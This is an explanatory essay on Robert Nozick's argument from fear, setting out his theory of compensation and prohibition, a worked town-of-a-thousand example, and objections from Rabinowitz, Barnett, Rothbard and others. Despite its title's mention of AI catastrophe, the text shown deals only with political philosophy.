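# Nozick's argument from fear and public anxiety about AI catastrophe

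## Rights, boundaries and compensation in Nozick's theory

The American philosopher Robert Nozick (1938–2002) put forward the argument from fear in the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). It addresses why societies forbid some acts instead of permitting them to anyone who compensates the victim afterwards. Nozick holds that people dread certain acts, assault being his main example, even when they know they would be fully compensated for the harm, and that nobody compensates those who live with the dread but never suffer the act. The argument depends on his theory of rights, and he presents it after another reason for forbidding acts, which concerns the price of a right.

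*Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, which won the 1975 National Book Award for Philosophy and Religion, argues that only a minimal state is legitimate, one that protects people against force, theft and fraud and enforces contracts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, such a state does not redistribute income, make people moral or protect them from harming themselves.

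Nozick begins from the claim that individuals have rights, though he admits that he has no precise theory of their moral basis. He treats a right as a limit on what other people may do (a "side constraint"), rather than as a goal to promote as far as possible. The difference matters when violating one person's rights would prevent several worse violations. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, which will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless the authorities punish somebody. Officials who only wanted to minimize violations of rights would have a reason to punish a man they knew to be innocent. Nozick holds that they may not do so, however many people the mob will kill, because there is no social being that suffers the loss and then enjoys the gain. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now and is better off later, but when officials sacrifice one man for a town, he loses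 and other people benefit.

*Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* (Vallentyne 2011) distinguishes infringing a right, which means crossing the limit it sets without suitable authorisation, from violating it, which means doing so without a conclusive justification. Lightly striking a man to save millions of lives might infringe his right without violating it. Vallentyne reads Nozick as treating almost every infringement as a violation. Nozick's rights protect the holder's choices and give way, if at all, only to avert "catastrophic moral horror", a possible exception that Nozick raises in a footnote and says he hopes largely to avoid discussing. Vallentyne doubts that the separateness of persons supports rights this strong, since rights could protect people firmly and still sometimes yield to the rights of others.

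Strict rights make even a minimal state hard to defend. Individualist anarchists, whose leading advocate at the time was the economist Murray Rothbard, object that a state punishes people for enforcing their own rights even though they do only what the state itself does. Nozick replies by imagining how a state could arise without wronging anyone. People in a stateless society buy protection from private agencies, and one agency, or a federation of them, comes to dominate a territory. A few independents live among its clients but have bought no protection. They judge for themselves whether someone has wronged them, and punish anyone they think has.

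Some independents will punish innocent clients of the dominant agency. The agency could review each case afterwards and act against an independent who had made this mistake, but by then the client may be badly injured or dead. Nozick therefore asks whether the agency may stop an independent in advance, even though the independent might have been right. He thinks he cannot answer until he has worked out when anyone may forbid an act rather than just collect compensation for the damage it does.

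### Boundaries, compensation and prohibition

Nozick pictures a line around each person in "moral space". The person's rights determine where this boundary lies, and an act that goes past it without the person's consent is a boundary crossing. Surgery, for example, is a boundary crossing only if the patient has not consented. John Locke, from whom Nozick takes much of his theory of natural rights, thought that some acts, including killing, remain impermissible even with consent. Nozick thinks consent can make any such act permissible, unless the person has acquired an obligation to someone else not to allow it.

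Full compensation is a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had not happened. The victim's own ranking of situations is the measure. If *u* stands for that ranking, a payment *c* fully compensates when

*u*(act done, *c* received) ≥ *u*(act not done, nothing received).

Economists would say the victim ends on at least as high an indifference curve, which joins all the situations a person regards as equally good.

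Nozick tentatively adds a condition that stops victims from increasing the compensation they are owed by failing to limit their losses. Suppose a man floods his neighbour's cellar. The neighbour could have carried the furniture upstairs in time and lost only $200, but left it there and lost $1,000. The man owes $200, because Nozick counts the loss that a reasonably prudent victim would have suffered. He ignores other difficulties ("shamelessly", he says), such as which baseline to use when the victim's position was already getting worse. He also leaves open whether the payment must satisfy the victim at the time of the act or at the time of payment. Using the later date would encourage boundary crossings, since the victim's hurt fades with time.

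In Nozick's sense, a system prohibits an act if it imposes a penalty on top of the compensation owed to the victims. For example, a law prohibits window-breaking if a man who breaks a $500 window must pay a $200 fine as well as $500 in compensation. Nozick offers this only as a sufficient condition; a state can also forbid an act and leave its victims with nothing. The alternative to prohibition is a pay-afterwards system, which permits boundary crossings provided that the victims receive full compensation. Under such a system, the man would owe only the $500.

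Nozick then asks why we should forbid any boundary crossing if the victim receives full compensation, and why we should not forbid every crossing the victim has not agreed to beforehand.

One reply to the first question is that culprits escape. Let *p* be the probability that the authorities catch a culprit and *G* his gain if they do not. If they do, he pays compensation *C*, suffers the strain and disgrace of arrest and trial *D*, and bears the cost of the proceedings *E*. Prospects for deterrence are poor whenever

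*p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) < (1 − *p*) × *G*.

Suppose a thief could gain $1,000 and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, with total costs of $2,500 if caught. The expected cost is $500, against an expected gain of $800. So even a system that lets people pay compensation afterwards needs penalties for those who hide or refuse to pay. But the need to deter evasion is no reason to punish someone who crosses a boundary openly and pays at once. To isolate that case, Nozick assumes that compensation is easy to collect, and in a note he imagines a central computer that transfers the money from one account to the other.

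### Who keeps the gain

Nozick's first substantial answer is about price. Suppose Ben would pay up to $900 for Ana's old boat, and Ana would accept $300 or more. Any price in between leaves both better off, and their combined gain is always $600. If they settle on $600, each gains $300. If Ana bargains harder and gets $800, she gains $500 and Ben gains $100.

If Ben instead takes the boat without asking and compensates Ana fully, he owes her $300, the sum that leaves her no worse off, and keeps the whole $600 gain. A system that lets people take first and pay afterwards therefore works like a rule that sellers must always sell at the lowest price they would accept. Nozick does not claim to know the fair price between $300 and $900, and he says that no acceptable theory identifies one. He objects that nobody has given a reason why all the gain should always go to one side, let alone to the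 side that did not ask.

Making Ben pay what he and the owner would have agreed on if he had asked would answer the charge of unfairness. Nozick calls this market compensation, and it will usually exceed full compensation. But somebody would have to work out the price afterwards, when both have reason to misstate what they would have settled for. The best way to discover the price is to let them negotiate first, and a penalty for taking the boat without consent gives Ben a reason to negotiate.

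The difficulty grows when several people want the same thing. Suppose that Carla, who would pay $1,200 for the boat, takes it from Ben and compensates him fully by paying about $900, which is what it is worth to him. Ben has made $600 by taking the boat first, and Nozick asks why such a middleman should receive anything. It is also unclear how much Ana is owed. Once she knows that buyers like Carla exist, she may no longer regard $300 as enough, because a boat she could sell for $1,000 is worth about $1,000 to her. Full compensation then depends on market prices, and Nozick wonders whether markets would exist in a society where people could take things as long as they compensated the owners.

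Nozick rejects a compromise that would require consent for taking a thing to use it, but would allow side effects, such as smoke that drifts over a neighbour's garden, without consent if they are fully compensated. His reason is that places to put smoke and waste can have a market price too.

This is a good argument for asking first, but it applies equally to taking a boat and breaking an arm, as long as the person who crosses the boundary gains more than the victim loses. If he gains less, a system that reliably enforced compensation would already give him a reason to stop. For example, if Ben valued the boat at $200, he would lose $100 by taking it and paying Ana $300. So if assault calls for prohibition in a way that taking a boat does not, the division of the gain cannot be the whole reason, and Nozick offers fear as another.

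### When asking first costs too much

Nozick does not think an unfair price is enough to justify penalizing every boundary crossing made without consent. Penalizing accidents would make life insecure for everybody, since people could be penalized despite the best intentions. He sets accidents aside and concentrates on people who know that they will, or might well, cross a boundary. Sometimes they cannot ask for consent because they have no way of reaching the victim or finding out who the victim will be. In other cases, asking is possible but absurdly expensive. Nozick's examples include a man who has taken a vow of silence in a monastery for six months and a victim who could be identified only by surveying the whole population.

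Transaction costs are the costs of finding the other party and reaching an agreement. If tracing Ana would cost Ben $1,000, he will not look for her, and under a prohibition neither of them gets any of the $600 gain. If he may take the boat and settle later, and settling costs $100, then $500 of the gain remains, and part of it could go to Ana on top of her $300. A policy concerned only with efficiency would allow any crossing that causes no fear whenever agreement beforehand costs even slightly more than compensation afterwards.

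Nozick rejects a general policy of allowing people to cross others' boundaries if they compensate them, even where the victim receives more than full compensation. Under such a policy, people know that others may use them as means and upset their plans at will, and he counts that knowledge as a burden on them. Some injuries may be impossible to compensate. Someone who crosses a boundary may also find afterwards that he cannot afford the compensation. Nozick therefore requires the benefits of crossing a boundary without consent to be "great enough", but he concedes that this phrase is of little help without some social mechanism for deciding when they are.

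For Nozick, a boundary crossing with compensation paid afterwards is permissible only if prior consent was impossible or very costly to negotiate. Meeting this condition is not sufficient, and he rules out crossings that cause general fear. He acknowledges that he has found no precise principle for the remaining cases.

### Property rules and liability rules

Nozick cites *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, by the legal scholars Calabresi and Melamed (1972), as independent work on similar questions. It was published two months after the date of the draft from which he took this discussion. Kennedy and Fisher (2006), in *Introduction to Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed*, count Calabresi among the most important pioneers of applying economics to law.

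A property rule, in their terms, protects an entitlement by requiring anyone who wants it to buy it at a price the holder accepts. A liability rule lets others take or destroy the entitlement if they pay a value that the state sets. Their third category, inalienability, forbids a sale even between willing parties. Nozick's two questions amount to asking why a society should have any property rules, and why it should have any other kind of rule.

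Calabresi and Melamed defend liability rules largely by pointing to bargains that fail. In one example, a town wants to turn a tract of land into a park, but a thousand people each own one parcel of it. Each owner values the parcel at $8,000, or $8 million in total, and the town's 100,000 citizens would pay an average of $100 each, or $10 million in total, so a sale could benefit everyone. But if enough owners hold out for a larger share of the $2 million difference, the price rises above what the town will pay and the park is not built. The state can avoid this by forcing the sale at a price it sets. Their other main example is accidents, since drivers cannot bargain in advance with everyone they might hit.

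They also address a question beginning law students ask: why doesn't the law simply charge a robber the value of what he took? They answer that an official valuation only approximates what the thing is worth to its owner, so a thief's willingness to pay that amount does not show that he values the thing more than its owner does. The law adds a criminal penalty, which they call an "undefinable kicker", to keep people from turning property rules into liability rules at will. Nozick's argument about price does not depend on this point. He assumes that the payment fully compensates the victim in the victim's own view, so there is no valuation error, and he still objects that the taker keeps all of the gain.

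The comparison shows a tension in Nozick's theory. If nobody may cross a person's boundary without consent, his first question seems to have a simple answer, which is that the crossing wrongs the victim even if the victim is compensated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads chapter 4 as presuming something weaker, that a right in itself is only a claim not to end up worse off, the kind a liability rule protects. On this reading, fear, the division of the gain and the impossibility of compensating some injuries then strengthen the claim until it works like a property rule. This fits the chapter well but is hard to reconcile with Nozick's view that individuals are inviolable, and with chapter 7, where a right in a thing is a right to determine what happens to it.

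Nozick needs the weaker conception to answer the anarchist. It allows the dominant agency to restrain independents whose methods are risky if it compensates them for the resulting disadvantages, for instance with free or subsidised protection. The argument from fear also depends on it, though less obviously. Someone who holds the stricter view already has a reason to forbid assault, and fear adds at most another. Fear is the deciding reason only if one grants, at least for the sake of argument, that full compensation could otherwise have been enough to permit assault.

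## The argument from fear, step by step

Nozick introduces fear with the example of a broken arm. A man slips in front of somebody's house, breaks his arm, sues, and collects $2,000. An acquaintance hears about it and thinks the man was lucky, since $2,000 fully compensates for such an injury. A stranger then tells the acquaintance that he may break the acquaintance's arm in the next month, and that he will pay him $2,000 if he does and nothing if he decides against it. Nozick expects the acquaintance to walk around apprehensively, jumping at noises behind him, rather than dwell on his good fortune.

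The injury and the payment are the same in both cases, and the acquaintance thought the payment was enough. But the injury is now in the future, someone may inflict it deliberately, and he does not know whether or when it will happen. In a note, Nozick suggests that the uncertainty may intensify the fear, and cites work by the psychologist Martin Seligman and others on unpredictable and uncontrollable events.

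If Nozick learned that someone might take his car in the next month, and that he would be fully compensated for the loss and inconvenience, he would not spend the month nervous. Taking the car and breaking his arm both cross a boundary, and the victim receives full compensation for either. Only the broken arm frightens people in advance, so fear is a reason to forbid breaking arms but not taking cars. Nozick sets aside injuries that no payment could make good.

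### The premises

Nozick moves from a single threat to a legal system in which anyone may assault anyone else as long as he pays afterwards. His argument against such a system has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People fear some acts even when they know that they would receive full compensation for them.
2. A system that permits these acts on condition of payment spreads fear among everyone who might suffer them.
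3. The system causes this fear. The person who eventually attacks someone did not cause it, so it is unclear why he should pay for it.
4. People who never suffer an attack receive nothing for their fear.
5. The public therefore has a legitimate interest in prohibiting these acts, even if attackers would compensate their victims in full.

Premise 2 is about general fear, which is felt by everyone who might suffer an act, including the many who never will. In the story of the broken arm, the stranger obviously causes the acquaintance's fear, so the story supports premise 1 but not premise 3. Under a law that lets anyone break an arm and pay for it, a resident can be afraid without fearing anyone in particular. The man who eventually attacks her may be someone she has never heard of, and she would have been just as afraid if he had moved away the year before.

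The definition of full compensation explains why paying for the assault leaves out the fear. If *u* again stands for the victim's own ranking of situations, a payment *c* fully compensates her when

*u*(fear, assault, *c* received) ≥ *u*(fear, no assault, nothing received).

She has lived with the fear whether or not anyone assaults her. The fear is on both sides, so the payment does not have to cover it. The right-hand side also describes everyone who escapes assault. They have the fear and receive nothing.

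Charging people for causing fear would create a different problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who frightened others might then owe compensation without ever having broken an arm.

The uncompensated loss can also go beyond nervousness. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, a doctoral thesis on Nozick's book, notes that people may lose the desire to make long-range plans if others can assault them at any time. An attacker has to compensate his victim for plans the assault interrupts, but if someone gives up planning because of what might happen, no particular person caused that loss or owes him compensation for it.

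Nozick asks whether the argument is too utilitarian, and how fear can justify stopping a particular attacker who did not produce it and is willing to pay compensation. He replies that it is natural to consider only the effects of an act when deciding whether to forbid it, but that the effects of permitting it also count. He thinks this is obvious once stated. A general permission to commit assault may add a great deal to the fear in a town, even if one more assault would add little. Nozick says it would be worth investigating how far the implications reach, but he does not do so.

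### A town of a thousand people

Suppose a town of 1,000 people permits assault on condition of payment. In one year there are ten assaults, each on a different person, and each attacker pays his victim $2,000, which is full compensation for the assault. The victims receive $20,000 between them. Each of the other 990 residents would pay $50 to be rid of the fear of assault. Together their fear comes to

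990 × $50 = $49,500,

and nobody pays them for it.

If the victims had been as afraid as everyone else, requiring attackers to compensate them for their fear as well would add only $500 to the $20,000. The 990 people who were not attacked would still receive nothing, which is why Nozick thinks even the most generous scheme for paying victims is inadequate.

The town could instead divide the $49,500 among the ten attackers and charge each another $4,950. This would pay the bill, but the charge would not measure anything a particular attacker had done. If one of them had stayed at home, the town would have had nine assaults and probably about as much fear. Each of the remaining nine would then have owed about $5,500 for doing exactly what he did before, which is the difficulty behind premise 3.

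Suppose each attacker values the assault at $3,000, so he is $1,000 better off after paying his victim. The ten assaults then produce a gain of $10,000 for attackers and victims taken together, but a loss of $39,500 once the fear of the other 990 people is included.

However, Nozick's argument does not require the total to be negative. If each of the 990 would pay only $5 to be rid of the fear, their fear would come to $4,950, which is less than the attackers' gain, but they would still not be compensated for it. Nozick gives no figure for how much uncompensated fear is enough to justify prohibition, though he allows, when discussing one way around his argument, that some fears may be too slight to justify it.

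The idea that fear can outweigh the injuries themselves is much older than Nozick's book. Wolff (2005), in *What's So Bad About Crime?*, quotes the English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that some crimes keep alive a "fear of boundless injury" in everyone within a certain circle. Bentham thought victims' actual losses were "relatively inconsiderable" compared with this fear. Wolff explains that this could be true even if each person is very unlikely to become a victim, because the harm happens to a few people while a great many can be afraid all the time. He is less sure that the fear actually outweighs the losses.

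Bentham's claim gives Nozick only partial support. Bentham was writing about crimes whose victims had no assurance of compensation, and he thought people feared them because the injury might have no limit. Nozick's argument requires fear that would remain even if people knew they would be fully compensated. Some of the fear Bentham describes would presumably disappear under that condition, so the amount of fear crime causes now does not show how much would remain in the town.

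### Public and private wrongs

Nozick uses the contrast between the arm and the car to explain part of the difference between private wrongs and wrongs with a public component. A private wrong, in his sense, is an act that people do not fear if they know they would be fully compensated for it, and only the injured party needs to be compensated. A wrong with a public component is an act that people fear even if they know they would be fully compensated. It affects people other than its victim because each time someone commits it, everyone else becomes more afraid that it will happen to them.

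Whether an act is a public wrong in Nozick's sense depends on whether people would fear it even if they were certain to be compensated. Many people worry about car theft because they might never get the car back, or because the insurer might refuse to pay. Guaranteed compensation would remove those worries, so they do not make car theft a public wrong.

On Nozick's argument, wrongs against property can be public wrongs, as wrongs against the body can. Burglary shows why the line between public and private wrongs should not depend on whether the wrong is to body or property. A burglar may take nothing but property, but burglary is still a public wrong if people would dread a stranger entering their home at night even with every item replaced. Wolff reports a conversation with a convicted housebreaker who gave up crime after his own parents were burgled. They lost hardly anything but were devastated,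 and he said he had had no idea that a break-in could do this to people.

Writers on criminal law use "public wrong" differently from Nozick. Lamond (2007), in *What is a Crime?*, argues that crimes involving fault are public wrongs because the public is responsible for punishing them, not because they wrong the public. On his account, they deserve punishment because they are seriously blameworthy and show disrespect for the values they violate. A theft that frightened nobody could be a public wrong by this standard. Nozick instead asks whether the act harms people other than its victim, regardless of blame.

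### Why payment does not remove the fear

Premise 1 is puzzling given Nozick's own definition of full compensation. Nozick asks what someone who is sure of receiving it would have to fear.

Raising the payment does not solve the puzzle. Suppose the stranger offers $500 more than full compensation, so that the acquaintance would get $2,500 for a broken arm. By his own ranking,

*u*(arm broken, $2,500 received) > *u*(arm unbroken, nothing received).

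He ought to hope that the stranger goes ahead. Nozick thinks he would still be afraid, and says the problem is to explain why there is any fear at all, not how much money would make up for it.

Nozick rejects the explanation that the victim is afraid the stranger will not stop at the arm. He thinks the puzzle would remain even if the stranger guaranteed compensation for whatever happened, or used an arm-breaking machine that could do nothing else.

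His own explanation is that fear is not a "global" emotion. A person judging whether an offer is worth having considers the whole package, the broken arm together with the money. Fear focuses on part of the package, here the pain and the injury, whatever the person thinks of the whole. Similarly, a woman who has chosen to have a knee operation may lie awake thinking about the incision and still be disappointed if the hospital cancels.

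Nozick says that his argument for prohibiting acts whose harms money could compensate for rests on this feature of fear. If fear followed people's judgements about the whole package, full compensation would remove the townspeople's fear, and premise 1 would be false.

That leaves the question of which parts of a package people fear. Nozick suggests that the answer might use an ordinary notion such as physical pain, or a term from psychology such as "unconditioned aversive stimuli", things a person or animal avoids without having learned to. He warns against assuming that only pain and injury qualify. People may also fear humiliation, disgrace or embarrassment, even when they know they would be compensated. He leaves open whether a different upbringing could remove such fears, and whether some are too irrational for policy to cater to.

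In his lecture, Wolff suggests another part of the package that money might not compensate for. He argues that Bentham's boundless injury cannot be all that troubles people about crime, because a tornado or a shark can threaten that too. A crime is also something one person does to another. Wolff quotes Jean-Jacques Rousseau's remark that the victim of an intended injury finds in it a contempt for his person, which is often harder to bear than the hurt. This could explain why the arm-breaking machine is so little comfort. It removes the danger that the stranger will go too far, but someone has still decided to use it on a man who never agreed.

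Wolff is careful about calling this fear. He thinks people fear the injury and also have a strong aversion to being made a victim, for which "dread" or "horror" might be a better word. Nozick's argument can accommodate this, since he speaks of anxiety and apprehension as well as fear. The argument requires an unpleasant state of mind that arises in advance and that a promise of payment does not remove.

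### Hiding the attacks and paying everyone

Nozick looks for ways around his argument, such as keeping the attacks secret. Attackers would compensate their victims immediately and bribe them to say nothing. Nobody else would hear about the assaults, so news of them could not make anyone think an attack had become more likely.

Nozick replies that people would still know what kind of system they were living under, and that this knowledge would make them apprehensive. Secrecy would also deprive them of the information they need to judge their risk. In the town of 1,000, a resident who can count ten assaults a year can estimate her risk at about one in a hundred. If every victim has taken money to keep quiet, she can't tell whether a year without reports had no assaults or two hundred.

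Nozick calls the case "highly artificial", and he admits that a law against such assaults would be hard to enforce, because victims who have taken both the compensation and the bribe will not complain. Laws against so-called victimless crimes are hard to enforce for the same reason, since everyone directly involved is content to keep quiet.

A more serious challenge comes from a man who announces that he will commit a certain act whenever he likes. He promises to compensate all his victims and everyone his announcement frightens, including people he never attacks. This addresses premises 3 and 4 directly. His announcement causes the fear, so he is clearly the one who should pay for it, and the people he never attacks receive money too.

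Nozick observes that almost nobody could afford this. If the announcement frightened a million people in a city, and each needed $50 in compensation, the announcer would owe $50 million before he had attacked anyone. But Nozick recognises that a very rich man might be able to pay, so he gives two further replies.

People would worry about announcements they had not heard, because they would know that the system permitted attacks after an announcement and that they might have missed one. No particular announcement would have caused this anxiety, so nobody in particular could be asked to compensate them for it. The original argument is thus "repeated one level up", with announcements in place of assaults. Nozick's largest concession is that the fears at this level may be too faint and insubstantial to justify prohibiting the announcements.

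He also returns to his argument about price and suggests that one might require the announcer to pay market compensation, the sum people would have agreed to in advance. Full compensation only has to satisfy people afterwards, when they see their fear very differently. A woman who has got through a frightening month unharmed might say that $50 makes up for it, although she would have asked for $500 at the start. Nozick thinks it is almost impossible to determine the right sum accurately without negotiating with people beforehand.

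Rabinowitz argues that the concession about faint fears leaves Nozick with no reason in principle to stop a very rich man from buying his way out of the prohibition on assault. Nozick's argument then depends entirely on the appeal to price. If the trouble is only that nobody can calculate a fair sum, the obstacle is practical, and Rabinowitz cannot believe that Nozick would be satisfied with that. On a stricter reading, the only just price is one that people have actually agreed to. The rich man would then need the consent of everyone he might attack, whether or not anyone was afraid of him.

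The argument from fear is strongest against a general permission to commit assault, under which fear is widespread and nobody has to compensate people for it. It is weaker against a single person who can identify and compensate everyone he frightens.

### The limits that Nozick sets

Nozick's argument applies only to acts that cross the boundary of someone's rights, so fear alone is not enough to justify a prohibition. A grocer may dread the supermarket about to open across the road more than she dreads a broken arm, but its owners do not cross her boundaries by selling cheaper food. The argument does not justify closing the supermarket, however many shopkeepers share her fear.

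In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy*, Eric Mack asks whether there is a right against fear and refers to the work of the political philosopher Hillel Steiner. Nozick does not assert such a right here. In his argument, the assault crosses the boundary, and the fear explains why compensating the victim is not enough. Mack's question still matters because the people whose fear goes uncompensated have not been assaulted.

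Acts are also exempt if the affected person has consented to them. A boxer may be terrified of a fight he has agreed to, but nobody hits him without his permission. Nozick says that someone who worries he might foolishly consent to something in future can protect himself by making a contract that rules it out, and that it would be unreasonable to restrict other people to relieve a man's fear of himself.

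The remaining limit is that Nozick assumes making attackers compensate their victims for the effects of an attack would not deter enough attacks to leave people unafraid. He says the argument from fear fails if this is wrong. Suppose hardly anyone in the town would get $2,000 worth of satisfaction from an assault. If the town reliably enforced payment, assaults might become so rare that people stopped thinking about them. Premise 2 would then be false of that town, even though assault would still be legal for anyone willing to pay. The argument about dividing the gain would still stand.

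Prohibition also has to make people feel safer than compensation alone would. Nozick accepts that it may not, since people would still be afraid if assaults were frequent and unpredictable despite the law. He thinks this is unlikely where the authorities catch most attackers and attackers fear the punishment. He also doesn't expect trouble from people who gain far more from an assault than their victims lose, because the theory of retribution he is using takes away any gain left after compensation, in addition to imposing the punishment. An attacker who gained $10,000 and paid his victim $2,000 would lose the other $8,000 and then face the penalty.

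Fear of crime can still do great harm where crime is already illegal. Wolff cites Eric Klinenberg's book about a Chicago heatwave that killed many elderly people. Deaths were disproportionately high in poor neighbourhoods with a lot of crime, where people were less likely to open their windows at night or go out to air-conditioned shops and cafés during the day. Laws against crime had not made these residents feel safe, though they might have been even more afraid without them.

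On this argument, the benefit of a prohibition is therefore how much less fear people would feel under it than if attackers only had to pay. If the 990 residents would still give $40 each to be rid of their fear after the town outlawed assault, the law would have removed $9,900 worth of fear out of $49,500.

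## Objections to the argument and replies to them

Nozick's critics mostly grant, or at least do not deny, that people would dread assault even if they were sure of full compensation. They object to his conclusion that this fear gives the public a reason to prohibit assault. Rabinowitz argues that Nozick already had a better reason for prohibiting it, and that the one he gives conflicts with his individualism. The individualist anarchists who replied to Nozick in the 1970s warned that if fear can justify force, people will be able to justify almost any use of force.

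### Whether the argument is needed

In his 1978 MIT thesis, Rabinowitz argues that Nozick can forbid assault without mentioning fear, by appealing to what Nozick calls the "root ideas" of his theory. These are that nobody may sacrifice one person for another's benefit or treat a person merely as a means, and that no person is a resource for others.

Rabinowitz tests them on a case in which John's daughter is drowning. Sam, a fisherman, has a rope in his boat and will let John use it for $4,000. John says that he may take it by force as long as he pays full compensation, which would be very little for a few minutes' use of a cheap rope. Rabinowitz assumes that any libertarian will side with Sam. He finds support in Nozick's remark that a medical researcher who synthesises a new treatment may refuse to sell it except on his own terms.

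None of Nozick's reasons for prohibiting compensated boundary crossings explains why Sam may refuse to let John use his rope. John can easily afford to compensate him and will not injure him. It may be slightly unfair for John to keep the whole gain, but it would also be unfair for Sam to charge as much as a desperate father would pay. Nor would people live in fear because a stranger might borrow their rope to save a life. So either Nozick has no argument for Sam's right to refuse, or he has to rely on the root ideas. But if those ideas forbid a father to take a rope without consent to save his daughter, they surely also forbid breaking someone's arm, so Nozick does not need the argument from fear to forbid assault.

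Rabinowitz turns the root ideas into a "principle of productive exchange", under which nobody may use force to make one person serve another productively. One person serves another productively if the second ends up better off than if the first had not existed or had had nothing to do with him. Sam would serve John productively by lending the rope, and a man would serve an attacker productively, in this odd sense, by letting himself be hit. Either may refuse, even if offered full compensation. Rabinowitz applies the principle only to acts that are reasonably certain to cross a boundary, and only where asking for consent is possible and not very costly, so accidents and risky acts need a different treatment.

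Rabinowitz then describes an assault that frightens nobody. B has always wanted to beat up a defenceless person. One night he comes across A, a stranger, asleep, and gives in to the urge to beat him up. In the morning B confesses, offers generous compensation and sincerely promises never to do it again. Rabinowitz is certain that Nozick would allow A to punish B, but A's fear cannot be the reason, because A feels none before or after the attack.

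Nozick partly supports his critics in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, where he says that if people raised among frequent, random assaults could learn to tolerate the risk, fear would not explain very deeply why societies prohibit assault. The root ideas do not have this weakness, because they forbid hitting a fearless man as strictly as hitting a timid one.

The sleeper case shows that fear cannot explain how B wronged A, but it is less clear that it shows anything about prohibition. Nozick asks what a society should permit, and if the law let people beat sleepers and pay compensation in the morning, everyone would have a reason to fear going to sleep. Rabinowitz anticipates a similar reply, in which A punishes B as a warning to others. He rejects it because it justifies force against B by what other people, acting independently of B, might do. His objection is a version of the complaint that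 Nozick's argument is too utilitarian, so the sleeper case counts against Nozick's argument only if that complaint is sound.

The state-of-nature setting also matters, because Rabinowitz assumes that nobody there has yet announced that certain acts will be punished. He thinks Nozick must distinguish acts that people may punish without warning from acts that they may punish only after a warning. Fear could still be a good reason to announce a rule against paid beatings. Once the rule was public, B could hardly object to being punished on the ground that this particular victim had slept through the danger.

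A second argument for the same conclusion does not make the first unsound. Some people need the argument from fear more than others, and the libertarian anarchist Randy Barnett does not need it at all. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes Barnett's 1977 reply to Nozick, which holds that compensation "does not make an aggression permissible or justified". For Barnett, calling something a right means that all violations of it should be prohibited, so he has no reason to ask why people may not commit assault and pay for it. Warren also reports Eric Mack's objection that this begs the question, because Nozick is asking whether a compensated boundary crossing violates a right in the first place.

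Someone who sides with John about the rope, by contrast, can appeal to Rabinowitz's rule of mutual aid. It lets a person cross another's boundary without consent if he clearly does so to prevent a serious and irreversible injury, does negligible harm and pays full compensation. Rabinowitz thinks that if everyone accepted this rule, people would be safer and hardly anyone would be more afraid. A person who accepts it has already agreed that compensation can sometimes replace consent, and needs to explain why it cannot do so for assault. Fear is plausibly part of the explanation.

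### Judging one act by a whole system

Nozick replies to the charge of utilitarianism by saying that the effects of permitting an act also count. This reply seems to conflict with his statements about rights. Roark (2007), in *Nozick's Failed Defense of the Just State*, quotes Nozick's statement that "no moral balancing act can take place among us", and takes him to mean that the overall social good cannot override a person's rights.

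Rabinowitz argues that the argument from fear conflicts with a principle he attributes to Nozick and calls the independence principle. Under this principle, whether one person may use force against another depends only on facts about the two of them, considered as isolated individuals in a state of nature. Suppose B tells A that he will hit him whenever he likes and compensate him each time. A can reply that B also owes him for the fear, and if B cannot afford the total, A may stop him for that reason alone. Between two people, then, fear is another harm that can be compensated. It goes uncompensated in principle only under a general permission to act as B does, so the argument from fear depends on the kind of fact that the principle excludes.

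Nozick has a good answer to the simplest form of the charge that his argument trades individual rights for the general good. Officials who punish an innocent man to calm a mob violate his rights, but a law against assault only stops people from hitting others without their consent. If nobody has a right to do that, legislators who weigh an attacker's wishes against his neighbours' fear are not trading away anyone's rights.

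But the answer assumes that the attacker has no right to hit people and then compensate them. A critic can say that anyone who already believes this has little use for the argument from fear. If compensation might otherwise have made the assault permissible, the attacker loses a freedom because of how people would feel if everyone had it, and the charge of utilitarianism has some force.

Another objection is that the fear a permission causes depends on how widely it applies. Suppose the town of 1,000 people outlaws assault but sells one licence every ten years, which lets the holder break one arm and avoid any penalty by paying the victim $2,000. A resident's chance of being the victim is one in 10,000 a year, compared with one in 100 when the town had ten assaults a year. Most residents would probably forget that the licence existed. Nozick remarks in a note that a lower probability can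 remove the fear an act would otherwise cause, so he would have difficulty using fear to object to the licence. Yet the person whose arm gets broken has the same complaint as before. A general permission to commit assault causes much more fear than a rationed one, but both expose people to attacks they have not agreed to.

Rabinowitz does not conclude that consequences are irrelevant. He thinks Nozick has no compelling reason to insist on the independence principle, at least for acts that people do for legitimate purposes but that put others at risk, such as driving or polluting. In ordinary life everyone both creates such risks and bears them, so it makes little sense to treat each one as a private matter between two people. He would judge public rules about risk by their results:

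1. Nobody faces more than a specified risk of having their boundary crossed.
2. People whose boundaries others do cross receive compensation for the harm.
3. People whom a prohibition disadvantages also receive compensation.
4. Among rules that achieve all this, the better ones produce more utility.

Somebody has to publish and enforce such rules, and Rabinowitz would use special principles, perhaps democratic ones, to decide who. An argument that counts everybody's fear fits easily into such a theory. But Nozick would have to give up a great deal to adopt it, because he wants to derive the state's powers from rights that individuals could exercise on their own.

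### Fear of other people and fear of the state

The anarchists' objection concerns Nozick's later use of fear, in his argument that the dominant agency may stop independents from punishing its clients. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he reasons that private enforcement exposes others to the risk of open conflict, "or just the fear of this outcome". Unlike assault, which is certain to cross someone's boundary, private enforcement may be done carefully and never punish an innocent person, yet under his argument the agency may still use force to stop it.

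Rothbard attacked this step in an essay that Mises Daily republished as *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*. Once fear of other people's risky activities can justify coercion, he writes, "any tyranny becomes justified", and nothing stops the minimal state from becoming totalitarian. On this reasoning, a state could ban alcohol because people who have been drinking commit more crimes and drive more carelessly, and compensate drinkers with free grape juice. It could also lock up all black teenage boys, whom Rothbard claims are the group most likely to commit crimes, and compensate them with good food and training in a trade. He expects readers to be appalled. He thinks the only principle that rules out such policies is that nobody may coerce a person who is not directly engaged in an overt act of aggression.

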